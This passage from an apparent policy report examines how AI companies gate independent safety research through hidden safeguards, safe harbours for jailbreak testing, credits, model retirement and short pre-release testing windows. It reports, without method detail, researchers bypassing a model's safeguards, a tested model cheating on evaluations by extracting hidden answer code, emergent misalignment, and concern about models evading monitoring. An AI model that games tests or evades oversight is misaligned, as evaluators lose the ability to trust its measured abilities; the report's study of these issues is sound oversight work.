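Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included safety experts who usually sided with the company. Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and said it would make the safeguards visible. In a later statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that it had made them invisible because people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points. A visible safeguard therefore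 has to be robust, according to the company, while an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and wrongly affect fewer users. The new version sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, but it also flags more harmless requests.

Telling users that a classifier has sent their request to a different model avoids deceiving them, but it can still distort safety tests. Suppose a team gives Fable 500 hacking tasks to find out how dangerous it is. Fable would solve 80 per cent of them and Opus 60 per cent, but the classifier sends 70 per cent of the tasks to Opus. The team would measure a success rate of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 per cent, which is accurate for what a member of the public can do with the product but too low for what Fable can do. The team could discard the 350 tasks that went to Opus, but the remaining 150 would be the ones the classifier rated least dangerous.

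To measure the underlying ability, the team would need a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Researchers who could once have tried to answer the question with a paid account therefore needed an invitation.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that Anthropic should have created a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that the company might need to check who its customers were. Under such a programme, Anthropic would still decide which researchers qualified.

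The classifiers also block harmless work, partly by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some hacking-related requests that it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Companies can reduce this margin later. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent, but continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A researcher with a harmless project might have waited two months for access, while one studying whether Fable could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous would still be blocked.

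A safety finding can also lead to everyone losing access. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. After the government gave approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

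External researchers lost Fable for almost three weeks, whether or not they had followed the rules. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Someone who discovers the next bypass might reasonably worry about causing another shutdown, even if the company promises not to punish them, because it can't guarantee that a government won't react.

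### How a safe harbour would work

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts.

Researchers need legal protection because of two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. It is not clear how either law applies to jailbreaking an AI model. But in 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss part of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, it argued that the newspaper had, in effect, hacked ChatGPT while investigating the model's outputs.

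Under a legal safe harbour, the company would first publish rules for testing. A researcher would test only the systems those rules covered, avoid harming users, and stop and report immediately if private data appeared. They would report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, the company would treat the research as authorised under both laws and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued over the research, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

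If the company and the researcher disagreed about whether the research had followed the rules, the researcher could defend their conduct in court rather than having to accept the company's decision. In the safe harbours of 2024, by contrast, Meta and Anthropic had kept that decision for themselves. The protection would cover only civil claims, because a company can't authorize a crime. Producing some kinds of images is illegal even as a test, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide separate guidance or protection for such work.

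A legal safe harbour would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. To protect access, Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside organisations approve researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit would receive access codes from the company, decide which of its researchers could use them, and take responsibility for any misuse. The company could trace each organisation's activity through the codes and would know that flagged requests came from an approved tester. The paper suggests piloting this through the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme in which AI companies already give researchers credits. Meta had used a similar arrangement to share social media data through the University of Michigan.

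Companies unwilling to share these decisions could instead let researchers appeal suspensions, preferably to an independent reviewer. The company would have to explain the outcome and restore the account if it had penalised good-faith research. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might be bad for business.

Advance approval would protect an experiment from interruption, but it would create new gatekeepers. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude organisations that criticise them. Universities could be cautious if they were responsible for misuse, and independent testers without an institution would have to find one willing to vouch for them. These testers could use an appeals process instead, but they would lose access while they waited for a decision.

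### The misuse objection

If companies promised not to suspend people who claimed to be testing safeguards, someone planning a cyberattack could pose as a researcher to avoid suspension.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, whatever they call themselves. Someone who attacks real systems, conceals a flaw or breaks the law would not qualify and could not claim the protection later. Companies could still pursue malicious users and would still be obliged to prevent misuse. The current rules may also deter academics, who have reputations to protect, more than criminals, who can ignore the terms of service.

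This reply is convincing for lawsuits, which happen after the fact. A company's civil claim would hardly have deterred a criminal who wasn't worried about prosecution. The reply is less convincing for account suspensions, which are meant to stop harm before it happens. A review that takes a week to identify someone posing as a researcher may come too late.

The potential harm has also grown since the proposal appeared in March 2024. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. For such a model, checking researchers before giving them a version with fewer safeguards is easier to defend than relying on appeals afterwards. It is less clear who should do the checking, because a company has information about threats that a university lacks but also has an interest in which findings become public.

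For an ordinary released model, a company could suspend a suspicious account immediately and still guarantee a prompt independent appeal. It could still stop an attack, and the main downsides for the company would be the staff time required and some loss of control over the outcome.

### What companies and governments have done since

In 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. They welcomed the change but found it unclear which activities were protected. OpenAI's current terms for individual users do not repeat the exemption, so a researcher has to look for it elsewhere.

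Anthropic has mostly created programmes that require an application. Through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, it can adjust safeguards for approved users. In mid-2026 it also announced a scheme through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for people who find hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. Under its Usage Policy, triggering a block is not in itself a violation, which should reassure someone whose ordinary test sets off a classifier.

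These programmes offer access to a less restricted model, which the 2024 proposal did not guarantee. But Anthropic sets the criteria and decides who meets them, so the programmes are closer to a licence than to a safe harbour. They also cover only particular fields. A researcher studying whether Claude manipulates lonely users, for example, would not obviously qualify for a programme in cybersecurity or life sciences.

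A 2023 petition asked for an exemption from Section 1201, the US law against circumventing technical protections, so that researchers could study bias in generative AI. The Department of Justice supported an exemption for good-faith AI research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected the request on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The Register agreed that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

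Even if the petition had succeeded, companies could still have closed accounts. It would have removed one possible lawsuit, much as a legal safe harbour would. A different kind of law would be needed to make companies provide access, such as the access rights, discussed later, for researchers who study large online platforms. Some of those researchers lost their accounts before the rights existed.

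### What a safe harbour would leave unprotected

A safe harbour protects access that a researcher already has. It can make people willing to run a wider range of tests on a public model, but it doesn't give them the model's raw chain of thought, its internals or an unreleased version, so they still can't answer questions that require those. It also doesn't affect whom a company invites to test its next model or whether the company renews a grant of free credits. A promise not to close an evaluator's account would not change a contract that lets the company review the evaluator's report before publication.

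A safe harbour's effect on self-censorship would therefore vary. In the earlier illustration, an evaluator with early access to models valued future access at 40 units and saw a 5 per cent chance of losing it. The evaluator withheld a finding worth 1.5 units because the expected loss was 2. Suppose the evaluator's ordinary account makes up 5 of the 40 units and a safe harbour reduces the risk to that account to 1 per cent. The expected loss falls to 0.05 × 35 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.8, which is still more than 1.5, so the evaluator still withholds the finding.

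A safe harbour would be more useful to an academic who needs only a public account, because it would cover all the access they could lose. If a doctoral student's whole thesis depended on that account, the same reduction in risk could be enough to make the student willing to publish.

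## Do research credits and company compute steer what gets studied?

An account with an AI company is of little use to a researcher who can't pay for the tokens. AI companies and cloud providers give some usage away as credits, and in 2026 they greatly expanded their programs for scientists. They choose who receives credits, for which topics, and which services and models the credits can buy. Any of these choices could change what people study, even if the companies never object to a result.

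### What the schemes offer

The main schemes run by OpenAI and Anthropic support either research about AI models or research that uses them as tools.

| Scheme | Purpose | Award | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Responsible deployment, risks and effects on society | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months, no extension |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment | Free API credits | Not stated |
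| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faster work in science, mathematics and engineering | Free use of OpenAI's leading models | Not stated |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientific projects | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Not stated in the August 2026 announcement |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Everyday use by research groups | Free seats, or $15 a month for higher limits | One year |

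Schemes for scientists are growing quickly. Anthropic previously capped its science awards at $20,000 for six months. OpenAI plans to start its programme with 10,000 people and expand it through 2027, according to its announcement, *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers*. The programme is part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

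OpenAI reviews applications for its $1,000 awards four times a year. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, which excludes testers who work alone. Recipients who change universities can't take the credits with them and must reapply. OpenAI encourages early-career researchers to apply, and they are among the people most likely to move.

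Cloud providers instead offer credits for renting general-purpose computers, on which researchers can run open-weight models. Adan and colleagues compared the terms that Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle had published by December 2025. Amazon's credits ran in twelve-month cycles and Google's expired at the end of each cycle. None of the programmes renewed automatically. Google also ran an academic programme for its open-weight Gemma models.

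Sometimes another institution hands out the credits, as the University of Toronto does with Claude credits and Stanford does with credits for Google's cloud. Companies can also contribute to a public fund. Anthropic and AWS are among the backers of the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025. These arrangements give the supplier less say over individual projects, although it still decides whether to contribute again.

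The published terms contain few rules about what recipients may publish. Adan and colleagues found no publication rules for any of the commercial programmes. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on weaknesses in its models and asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for AI for Science give it no right to review papers. But recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may use their names and photographs in advertising indefinitely. It can also cancel the programme at any time. A chemist might not mind these terms, but a researcher who plans to test Claude's safety later might not want to appear in an advertisement for it.

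An award doesn't always lead to research. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes receiving a 25-seat workspace and asking a US university for permission to use it with supervised students. The university required a review even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, Lavinda had received an automated ticket but no decision. This is one case, reported by the applicant, but it shows how a company could count 25 seats as awarded before the planned group had started work. Universities with established approval procedures may therefore get more research out of the same award.

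### How many tests a grant buys

The agent evaluation described earlier used 100 steps per attempt and added 2,000 tokens at each step. The cost estimate here uses Anthropic's list prices for its Opus models in late 2025: $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written, and a discounted $0.50 per million for rereading text the model had recently processed. It assumes that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step and that the rest is output from the computer it is using.

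Over 100 steps, the model reads about 10.1 million tokens. Of these, 200,000 are new and cost $1, and the other 9.9 million qualify for the discount and cost $4.95. The model also writes 50,000 tokens for $1.25, so one attempt costs $7.20.

| Test | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $1,000 | Attempts for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, 500 tokens read and 500 written | $0.015 | 67,000 | 3.3 million |
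| Agent, 100 steps | $7.20 | 139 | 6,900 |
| Agent, 100 steps, no discount on repeated text | $51.75 | 19 | 970 |
| Agent, 200 steps | $24.40 | 41 | 2,000 |

Fifty tasks with five attempts each would cost $1,800 at the discounted rate. At similar prices, OpenAI's largest grant would cover just over half of this evaluation for one model at one setting. If the model wrote another 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per step and then discarded them, each attempt would cost $12.20 and the grant would cover about 82 attempts.

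The size of the grant favours some kinds of research, whatever topics the company invites. With $1,000, a doctoral student can ask a chatbot tens of thousands of questions but can't properly test whether an agent will sabotage a long task. Researchers may also design cheaper tests so that others can afford them. AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages, has a smaller version for this reason.

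Researchers with enough computing power of their own could avoid some of these constraints by studying open-weight models, but older surveys suggest that many academics lacked it. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent had adequate computing resources.

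These figures predate the large expansion of free access in 2026. They also mostly concern the chips needed to train and run models, whereas someone testing a closed model needs money for tokens. But a researcher without chips has more reason to study whatever a company offers through its API. Public computing programmes, covered in a later section, can weaken that incentive.

### Topics the company chooses

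OpenAI lists seven areas of interest for its $1,000 grants, including alignment, misuse, fairness and how models work internally, and applicants may propose other topics. Several of the listed areas could produce findings that embarrass the company. But OpenAI assesses whether each proposal fits the programme's "research priorities", and it doesn't publish rejected proposals, so outsiders can't see how much the list affects which proposals it funds.

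Harrington and Vermeulen warned in 2024 that developers' control over access programmes lets them favour research that matches their own priorities or poses less commercial threat. This warning is a reason to look for bias in the awards, but it doesn't show that companies have rejected commercially threatening proposals.

Companies sometimes invite research that their credits can't fully support. OpenAI invites researchers to ask how its models work "mechanistically", but the credits only cover its public API, which doesn't expose a closed model's internal activations. It also invites research on misuse while holding recipients to its ordinary usage policies. Anthropic's science programme likewise gives no exemption for jailbreaking research, and the company enforces its rules when an account's rate of violations reaches a threshold. So researchers can receive credits to study safety and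 still have good reason to avoid the tests most likely to trigger enforcement.

The largest published awards are for using models rather than testing them. A biologist can apply to Anthropic for up to 50 times the maximum that OpenAI offers for research on risks. These awards come from different companies and serve different purposes, and designing proteins may need far more computing than surveying a chatbot's biases. But a computer scientist who could do either kind of work would find much more free computing for using models.

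Companies can also narrow the topics within a scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic announced themed calls for its science programme, starting with rare diseases, because it had found that projects were more productive when several recipients worked on related questions (Anthropic, 2026). This is a sensible reason, and coordinated work on rare diseases could be very valuable, but themed calls also give Anthropic more say over which questions get studied.

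Anthropic's fellowships for AI safety research probably influence the agenda more than its credits do, because they pay for people's time. Fellows work with Anthropic mentors on some of the company's "highest priority" safety questions. The company reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship.

Research that follows a company's priorities can still produce findings the company may not welcome. One of the fellows' projects was on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait to another model through training data that appear unrelated to it. This finding is awkward for any company that trains models on other models' outputs. The fellowship's agenda might still neglect questions that Anthropic has little reason to prioritize, such as whether a company like Anthropic should be building these systems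 at all.

### Services the company sells

Before 2025, few people would have considered the study of insecure code important to alignment. Researchers discovered its relevance partly because OpenAI sold a general fine-tuning service that let customers supply their own training examples.

Early that year, Jan Betley and colleagues used the service to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised AI ruling over humans or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from ordinary GPT-4o. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.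 Their experiment required the ability to train the model as well as question it, but not an invitation from OpenAI or access to the model's parameters.

Other researchers then moved much of the work to open-weight models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews studies that produced emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Even a very small adjustment to a model's parameters could cause it. These models also let researchers look for the internal changes involved, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not. Research on the mechanism therefore did not depend on that service, though the service was important for showing the effect in a leading commercial model.

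Repeating the original experiment is becoming impossible. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new organisations, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from existing customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new versions. On 14 January OpenAI will shut down the remaining GPT-4o models and all fine-tuned versions of them, after which researchers will no longer be able to test the original misaligned models.

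According to Tessl, a company that sells AI coding tools, OpenAI told developers that its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning. That may be true for a business that wants a chatbot to use the right jargon, but safety researchers need fine-tuning to study what the training does to the model. There is also a security argument for closing the fine-tuning service, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. Nothing suggests that OpenAI closed it to prevent embarrassing research.

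Ending public fine-tuning stops customers from using the service to make a new model misaligned. But OpenAI will still train its own models on narrow tasks, and outsiders will have no equivalent way to find out whether this has unexpected effects. Anthropic has not filled the gap. According to its science programme's help page, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its own API, and the programme did not cover a preview on Amazon's cloud platform.

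### Models the company keeps running

Researchers who can't download a model can't keep a copy for later studies, so their work can suffer when the company retires it. About a hundred academic papers had used OpenAI's original Codex, a code-writing model unrelated to its current product of that name, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023). OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, dates the Codex notice 20 March 2023 and the shutdown 23 March.

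According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo and suggested that it would give better programming results. A better model helps someone building a product, but researchers can't use it to replicate a study of Codex. Suppose one team found that Codex wrote insecure code in 40 per cent of tests, and another found a rate of 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second team could not tell whether the first had made a mistake or the new model was safer.

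After researchers objected, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher programme for a limited period, without saying how long. It later recorded 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for code-davinci-002, the main version. Researchers gained about nine months, but those who relied on the programme needed OpenAI's approval to check work they could previously have checked with an ordinary account.

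OpenAI has since promised at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It may shut down preview models with about two weeks' notice. Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity with the sales team, but a researcher with a $1,000 grant probably couldn't afford it.

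The notice is longer, but the models still don't last long by academic standards. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to close API access to that version on 11 December 2026, together with o3. It retired GPT-4 and o1 in October. On 14 October, it gave only three months' notice for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models due to close in January 2027. That is half the notice its policy promises for generally available models, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its list of closures.

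Suppose a student tested GPT-5 for deception in the spring of 2026 and submitted a paper that summer. If reviewers ask for another experiment in January 2027, the student can't run it on the same model. The student might reasonably respond by choosing a shorter project, testing several models briefly or using an open-weight model from the start. The student can't track one model's behaviour over three years, however important the question. Saved transcripts let other people check how the student scored the answers, but not test a new explanation for them.

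Keeping old models available costs companies money and uses chips that could serve newer ones. Some older models also have weaker safeguards. A company could limit these costs by keeping a few scientifically important models running at low capacity for researchers, as OpenAI briefly did with Codex. But the company would then be choosing which past findings others could check.

### Whether credits add research or redirect it

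Much of the research that companies subsidise might never have happened without that support. If so, an incomplete set of studies on company-approved topics is better than none, and nobody is worse off.

Small grants probably do little to steer what gets studied. IrokoBench, which tested language models in 17 African languages, used OpenAI credits alongside support from Google, Oracle, Cohere and a philanthropic fund. OpenAI's contribution probably helped the team do more of what it already wanted to do. An offer of $1,000 seems unlikely to persuade an established research group to abandon its agenda. Credits also let people at poorer universities study models that would otherwise be available mainly to those at richer ones.

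The argument is weaker when the subsidy determines how someone spends their time. A student with one year for a project may choose between testing an agent, which needs $5,000 of computing, and using a model to analyse biological data, for which a company will provide the credits. If the student chooses biology because of the credits, there is one more biology paper and one fewer safety paper, but the company's funding records would show only the biology paper.

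Existing data can't separate the two effects. Lavinda examined ten access programmes in September 2026 and found that seven reported nothing about how recipients used their awards or what they produced. Lavinda recommends that programmes report how many awards are used at all, how long recipients take to start using them, and whether the work is still active after, say, 90 days. These figures would help identify wasted credits. To show whether credits changed what people studied, programmes would also have to publish what happened to the applicants they turned down.

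Some of the records needed to test whether credits steer research probably exist. Under the rules of Anthropic's AI for Science program, credits go to the eligible applications with the highest scores. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so researchers could compare their later work. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and the unfunded group publishes 40 papers, 25 on topics the company listed and 15 on other topics. If the funded group publishes 45 on the listed topics and 15 on others, the credits have added 20 papers without displacing any. If the funded group also publishes 40 papers, but 32 are on the listed topics and only 8 on others, the credits have moved seven papers towards the company's priorities.

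Safety programmes could allow the same comparison if they scored applications and released the scores in confidence. The comparison would still miss researchers who changed their plans to fit the topic list before applying, because the list influences them whether or not their applications succeed. To measure that influence, a funder could ask researchers to record their preferred projects before it announces the topics, then see which projects they submit. A company could also introduce a new theme at some universities a year before others and compare what researchers in the two groups study during that year.

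## Who gets to test a model before release, and on what conditions?

A paid account or a grant of credits gives researchers access only to models a company has already released. They need an invitation to test a model while the company can still delay the launch or change the safeguards. The company decides who gets one, which version they see and how long they have, and it usually writes the public summary of the tests.

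### From invitation to system card

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, leaves the choice of testers to each company. Its members may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative, given the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. These criteria are sensible, but each developer applies them itself, and outsiders don't see which assessors it rejected.

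OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the process after assessors are chosen. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive access to the model, by default a version intended for release. OpenAI provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. After testing, OpenAI reviews what the assessors want to publish (the next section covers this review), and a summary usually appears in the system card.

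Assessors have the most control in what OpenAI calls independent evaluations, where they apply their own methods to a question such as whether the model can plan laboratory work. In a methodology review, they comment on experiments that OpenAI has run. OpenAI used this approach for its experiments on whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss, its open-weight model, into a serious biological or hacking threat. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the rest of their advice.

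OpenAI also asks subject experts to try a model and fill in surveys. For GPT-5, biologists used a helpful-only version on scenarios they had devised and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI incorporates the experts' judgements into its own assessment.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors in money, API credits or both, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. This policy doesn't guarantee assessors an invitation to test the next model.

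Companies also choose how much of the testing to report. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers' safety practices, OpenAI said it reports assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Another answer acknowledged outside testing but withheld the testers' names. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluations disclose the system tested, the methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list does not include how the tester was chosen.

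Government testers also depend on voluntary agreements. In 2025 OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI describes the early access as a chance to understand the system, and the government team carried out its test attacks after the product's release.

In September 2026 OpenAI expanded what it invites outsiders to assess. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks of an activity are under control. Assessors would check whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewarded deception. Outsiders cannot answer these questions with a public account, and the answers could embarrass the company. However, OpenAI chose the areas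 to assess and expects to divide the work among several assessors by expertise, so each might see only part of the argument.

### How long testers get

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published testing dates and spot-checked the results. The table combines some of those dates with accounts from testers. A dash marks published dates without a stated limit on the findings.

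| Model and launch | Tester | Testing window | What the tester left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with first access on 10 July | Relied partly on OpenAI's own statements |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week, from 22 September | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, from 4 November | Did not assess alignment or misuse, or verify OpenAI's assurances |
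| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days, from 13 November | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | First version on 24 January; length not stated | Gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days, 2 to 9 April | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Could not verify the final safeguards |
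| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Had no robust measure of the model's abilities |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Among the testing periods of known length in the table, only METR's for GPT-5 comes close. METR received the model 20 business days before launch but did the work in three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release.

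These cases are not a random sample, because companies had outsiders test many other models without publishing how long the testers had. Those testers could have had more time or less.

A company can't simply start outside testing earlier, because the finished model may not exist until shortly before the launch. METR, for example, reports that it received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

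METR nominally had two weeks to test the model, but only two days between OpenAI's warning about a bug and the draft. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld news of the bug, and its warning helped METR avoid publishing wrong results. OpenAI could still have delayed the launch to allow more thorough testing.

### What short windows favour

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, already had the tests it needed for GPT-5.5 and reached a clear conclusion in eight days. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), SecureBio found that the model could help solve problems in virology laboratories at an above-expert level.

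Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of scheming, because it lacked suitable tests and expected that developing them would take significant time. Anthropic launched the model less than two weeks after Apollo first received a version of it. Apollo's decision was honest, and Anthropic reported it in the model's system card. But an evaluator that regularly gets a week has good reason to prepare tests it can run in a week, even if the most important question about the next model requires different ones.

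Besides limited time, cheating by the model was an obstacle to testing. METR (2026) had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw chain of thought and a version with fewer safeguards. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software.

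The time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks could measure, when it counted them as successes. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

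It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. That may well be right, but when an evaluator's own measurement fails, its verdict depends more on what the company tells it. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It could not check OpenAI's assurance that training had not given the model an incentive to mislead the evaluation, but assumed this was true.

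METR also worried that future models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade monitoring. It thought evaluators could not check for this through ordinary pre-release testing, which doesn't reach a company's internal systems. More testing time would not solve that problem, which is one reason evaluators have sought to work inside companies.

The UK AI Security Institute had early access to GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final version before launch. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Transformer reports that OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and said separate outside tests had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak. Pre-release access let the institute find a weakness in time for OpenAI to address it, but the public had to rely on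 OpenAI's claim that the fix had worked.

### Benchmark makers and their largest customers

Organisations that write standard tests, or benchmarks, also want companies to keep working with them. A benchmark has more influence when companies cite it at model launches, and its makers may need companies' money or early access to models to maintain it. Two disputes show how this dependence can affect what the public learns.

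Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original and very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch disclosed in a new version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the project.

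Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the arrangement until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, admitted that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six of them had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most were unsure whether they would have contributed had they known.

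Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke the promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10 per cent, which shows that it was willing to publish a number much less flattering than its funder's. The earlier figure could still be accurate, because the released model was different and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The clearest harm was that readers and contributors judged the benchmark for more than a month without knowing who had paid for it. Epoch's admission is first-hand evidence that it accepted the secrecy clause too easily.

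The second dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, whose operators let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names, as Meta did with its 27 variants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of the site's comparisons. They objected that companies could choose to publish only their best scores, and argued that the site gave a few companies far more data than others. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent.

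Arena data matter because developers can train on them. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. A model trained this way may win more votes on the site without being better at anything else.

The operators replied that they had publicly described their policy on private tests, that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, and that it was not unfair to the others if one company chose to submit more. They also disputed some of the figures, including the share of open models. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so the critics had an interest in the rankings too. Votes cast after a launch should gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but the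 error would be largest at the launch, when the score gets the most attention.

Equal rules would not have removed the advantage of companies that can afford to build 27 variants. The operators also had a reason to keep private testing, whatever its effect on the rankings, because unreleased models from leading companies attract voters. When Meta launched Llama 4, it promoted the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. The operators' interest in Meta's future models did not stop them from publicly criticising the company and changing their rules, but they did so only after the score had appeared.

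### Models released to a chosen few

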